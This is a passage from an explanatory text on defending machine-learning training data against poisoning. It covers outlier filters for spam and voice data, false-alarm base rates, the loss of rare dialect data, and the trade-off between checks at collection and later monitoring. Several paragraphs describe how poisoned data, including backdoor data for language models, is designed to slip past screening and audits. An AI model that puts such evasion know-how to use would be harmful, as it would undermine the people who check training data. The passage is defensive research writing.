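The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each version. About half of the 50 validation emails were legitimate. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values therefore caught every attack email without a false alarm.

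This is a strong result for a small experiment, but with zero false alarms in 120 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. None of the candidates was a legitimate email, so the test did not measure how often the method would reject a real message from an unusual sender.

The defence failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one future message. If only 10 of 10,000 emails in the pool come from Hartwell, a validation set of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing one. An attack email that causes only Hartwell's mail to be misclassified will therefore usually seem harmless.

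Paudice and colleagues call the method "computationally very expensive". Screening 10,000 emails, with new samples drawn for each, takes 100,000 training runs. This is practical for a word-counting filter, which trains on 20 emails in a fraction of a second. But if each run took ten minutes, the screening would take almost two years on one machine.

### Bad data that looks ordinary

The specially designed examples in the outlier test were easy to find because they weren't designed to evade filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that bad data can be designed to get past common outlier filters. Adding 3% bad data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that rates film reviews from 12% to 29%.

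Outlier filters suit faults that arise independently, such as those of separate broken sensors, but an attacker can plan all the bad items together. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the builder's methods. Few outsiders know that much, but a data engineer might. The researchers also assumed that nobody checked the data by hand.

Recent filters work well against some attacks and fail against others. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, built one for short voice commands. It groups similar recordings without using their labels, then discards any recording whose label differs from the most common one in its group. In the main test, about 5,400 recordings contained a planted sound and had a wrong label:

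| Filter | Poisoned recordings removed | Good recordings removed | Success of the attack after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Activation clustering (older method) | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures (older method) | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| New filter | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

Removing 70% of the poisoned recordings did almost nothing to stop the attack, because about 1,600 remained and a few dozen were enough for it to work. Even the new filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings in one variation of the attack.

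Results for language models are worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three outlier detectors and a language-model judge on training examples contributed by the public. In most settings, they caught no poisoned examples, and the best F1 score was 0.378. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents that were not told to look for poisoning flagged altered datasets in only 6% of 450 runs.

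In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried eleven data-level defences, some of which used full knowledge of the alteration. Altered data survived all of them, although in most tests they had altered the whole dataset. A clean screening result is therefore good evidence that data is free of crude faults, but only weak evidence that a capable attacker hasn't altered it.

### When most rejected items are good

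Even an accurate filter can reject more good items than bad ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 recordings are bad, and a filter catches 90% of the bad ones but also rejects 5% of the good ones. It rejects 90 of the 100 bad recordings and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 585 rejected recordings, or about 15%, are bad. In general,

share of rejected items that are bad = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

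where p is the share of bad items in the data, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The same filter gives very different results as p changes:

| Bad items in the data | Bad items rejected, of 10,000 | Good items rejected, of 10,000 | Share of rejected items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

At 1%, the filter is still useful, because only 10 of the 9,415 recordings it keeps are bad. But a rejection does not prove that a recording is bad, let alone that its supplier cheated.

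These rates are realistic. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for pairs of images and text that removed 98.4% of poisoned items and 5.4% of clean ones, averaged over 19 attack settings. At those rates, if 1% of the data were poisoned, only about 15.5% of the items the filter removed would be poisoned. The voice-command filter discarded 5.45% of the recordings, or about 4,700, when none were poisoned.

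A filter probably does not reject good items at random. Li and colleagues note that rare but harmless examples can also receive extreme scores. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 good recordings come from Glaswegian speakers, and the filter rejects half of these because they sound unlike the rest. If it also rejects 4.1% of the other good recordings, its overall false alarm rate is 5%. The builder would lose 100 Glaswegian recordings, more than the 90 bad recordings the filter caught, and could not tell this from the overall rate. No published study seems to have measured this effect for dialects.

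An outlier filter can also discard unusual legitimate mail, which can make an attack easier. In the earlier SpamBayes example, ten legitimate emails contained the name "Hartwell", and an attacker needed 92 spam emails to raise its raw score to 0.9. If the filter discards five of those ten, the attacker needs only about 46.

Builders can reduce the loss by rejecting a recording only when two filters both flag it. If both have the rates above and err independently, together they catch 81 of the 100 bad recordings and reject only about 25 good ones, so 77% of the rejected recordings are bad. But when one filter wrongly flags a Glaswegian recording, the other often will too, so the remaining false alarms may fall even more heavily on rare speech.

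*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) repairs suspicious images instead of discarding them, by changing them slightly to resemble a mostly clean reference set. This keeps more data, but a similar method for speech might remove the features that make a dialect recording useful.

It is safer to set rejected items aside and have someone check a random sample from each group of speakers or senders before deleting any.

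### Should defence concentrate on collection?

Screening misses some bad data and discards some good data, so a builder might prefer to put most of the effort into collection. The argument for this is that evidence of where the data came from is lost later, repairs cost more by then, and a model cannot learn what is missing from its data. The alternative is to accept some bad data and rely on robust training, monitoring and retraining.

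Physical evidence disappears over time. A technician can test a pressure sensor on the day it sends a strange reading, but a year later someone may have thrown the sensor away. Records of where the data came from last longer if the company stores them with the data, so when they are lost, it is often because the company chose not to do this.

Monitoring can also produce evidence that wasn't available when the data was collected. For example, if most of the bursts a model misses are on pipes that one inspector visited, the company has a reason to check that inspector's old readings. Draganov and colleagues found that auditing a finished model sometimes revealed an attack that screening had missed, though less often when the model contained a backdoor. They recommend combining provenance, checks on whole datasets and audits after training.

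How much work it saves to correct data before training depends on the model. Correcting a label before training takes one edit, while correcting it afterwards also requires a new training run, and the model makes wrong predictions in the meantime. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, favour checking data first because poisoning can have serious effects later and builders cannot always monitor the training of large image models closely. The argument for checking first is much weaker for an office spam filter that retrains every week, since the next scheduled run can use the corrected label with almost no extra work.

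Checks at collection also cost money for every item, including the good ones. If 1% of 100,000 labels are wrong and a second person spends one minute checking each label, the checking takes about 1,670 hours, or 1.7 hours per error. Collecting more data may be cheaper when errors are random. Under the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule, 56% more examples make up for 10% wrong labels, while having a second annotator label every item doubles the work.

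A model can recover the truth from readings with scattered errors, but not if all the readings share the same error. In Cormack and Kołcz's study, a filter apparently became more accurate than expert labellers despite the scattered mistakes in its training labels.

Better training can also limit deliberate damage, at least in theory. In the spam test by Koh and colleagues, the added examples amounted to about 3% of the number of clean emails. A rule with a 3% error on clean data would therefore have made mistakes equal to at most about 6% of that number, even if it got every added example wrong. With enough data, a learner that chose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the combined data would have had an error of about 6% or less, rather than the 24% in the test. Finding that rule usually takes too long, so practical methods use approximations that a few well-chosen examples can mislead.

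One robust method divides the data among many models and takes a majority vote. Suppose 100 models train on separate parts of the data, and 70 of them call an email ham. Each bad item affects only one model, so even with 19 bad items, ham still wins by at least 51 to 49. To guarantee the same protection against the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, a builder would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text. Huang and colleagues note that such methods tolerate only a tiny share of bad data and often reduce accuracy.

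Other adjustments also involve trade-offs. Nelson and colleagues tried resetting SpamBayes's thresholds to suit the data after each training run. During a dictionary attack, no legitimate email went to the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. Koh and colleagues warn that making a model less sensitive to individual examples can leave it more vulnerable to a planned attack. A similar setting helped the filter in Cormack and Kołcz's study cope with honest mistakes, so a builder has to consider whether honest mistakes or planned attacks are more likely.

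Checks at collection cannot help when correct data later goes out of date, as it did when scammers began sending fake invoices. Only monitoring and retraining can deal with this.

However, these later defences still depend on some trustworthy data, as the Boiling Frog attack showed. An office that independently checks a few hundred new emails each month can tell whether retraining has improved its filter. Without those checks, it can only test the new filter against labels that may contain the same mistakes as the training data.
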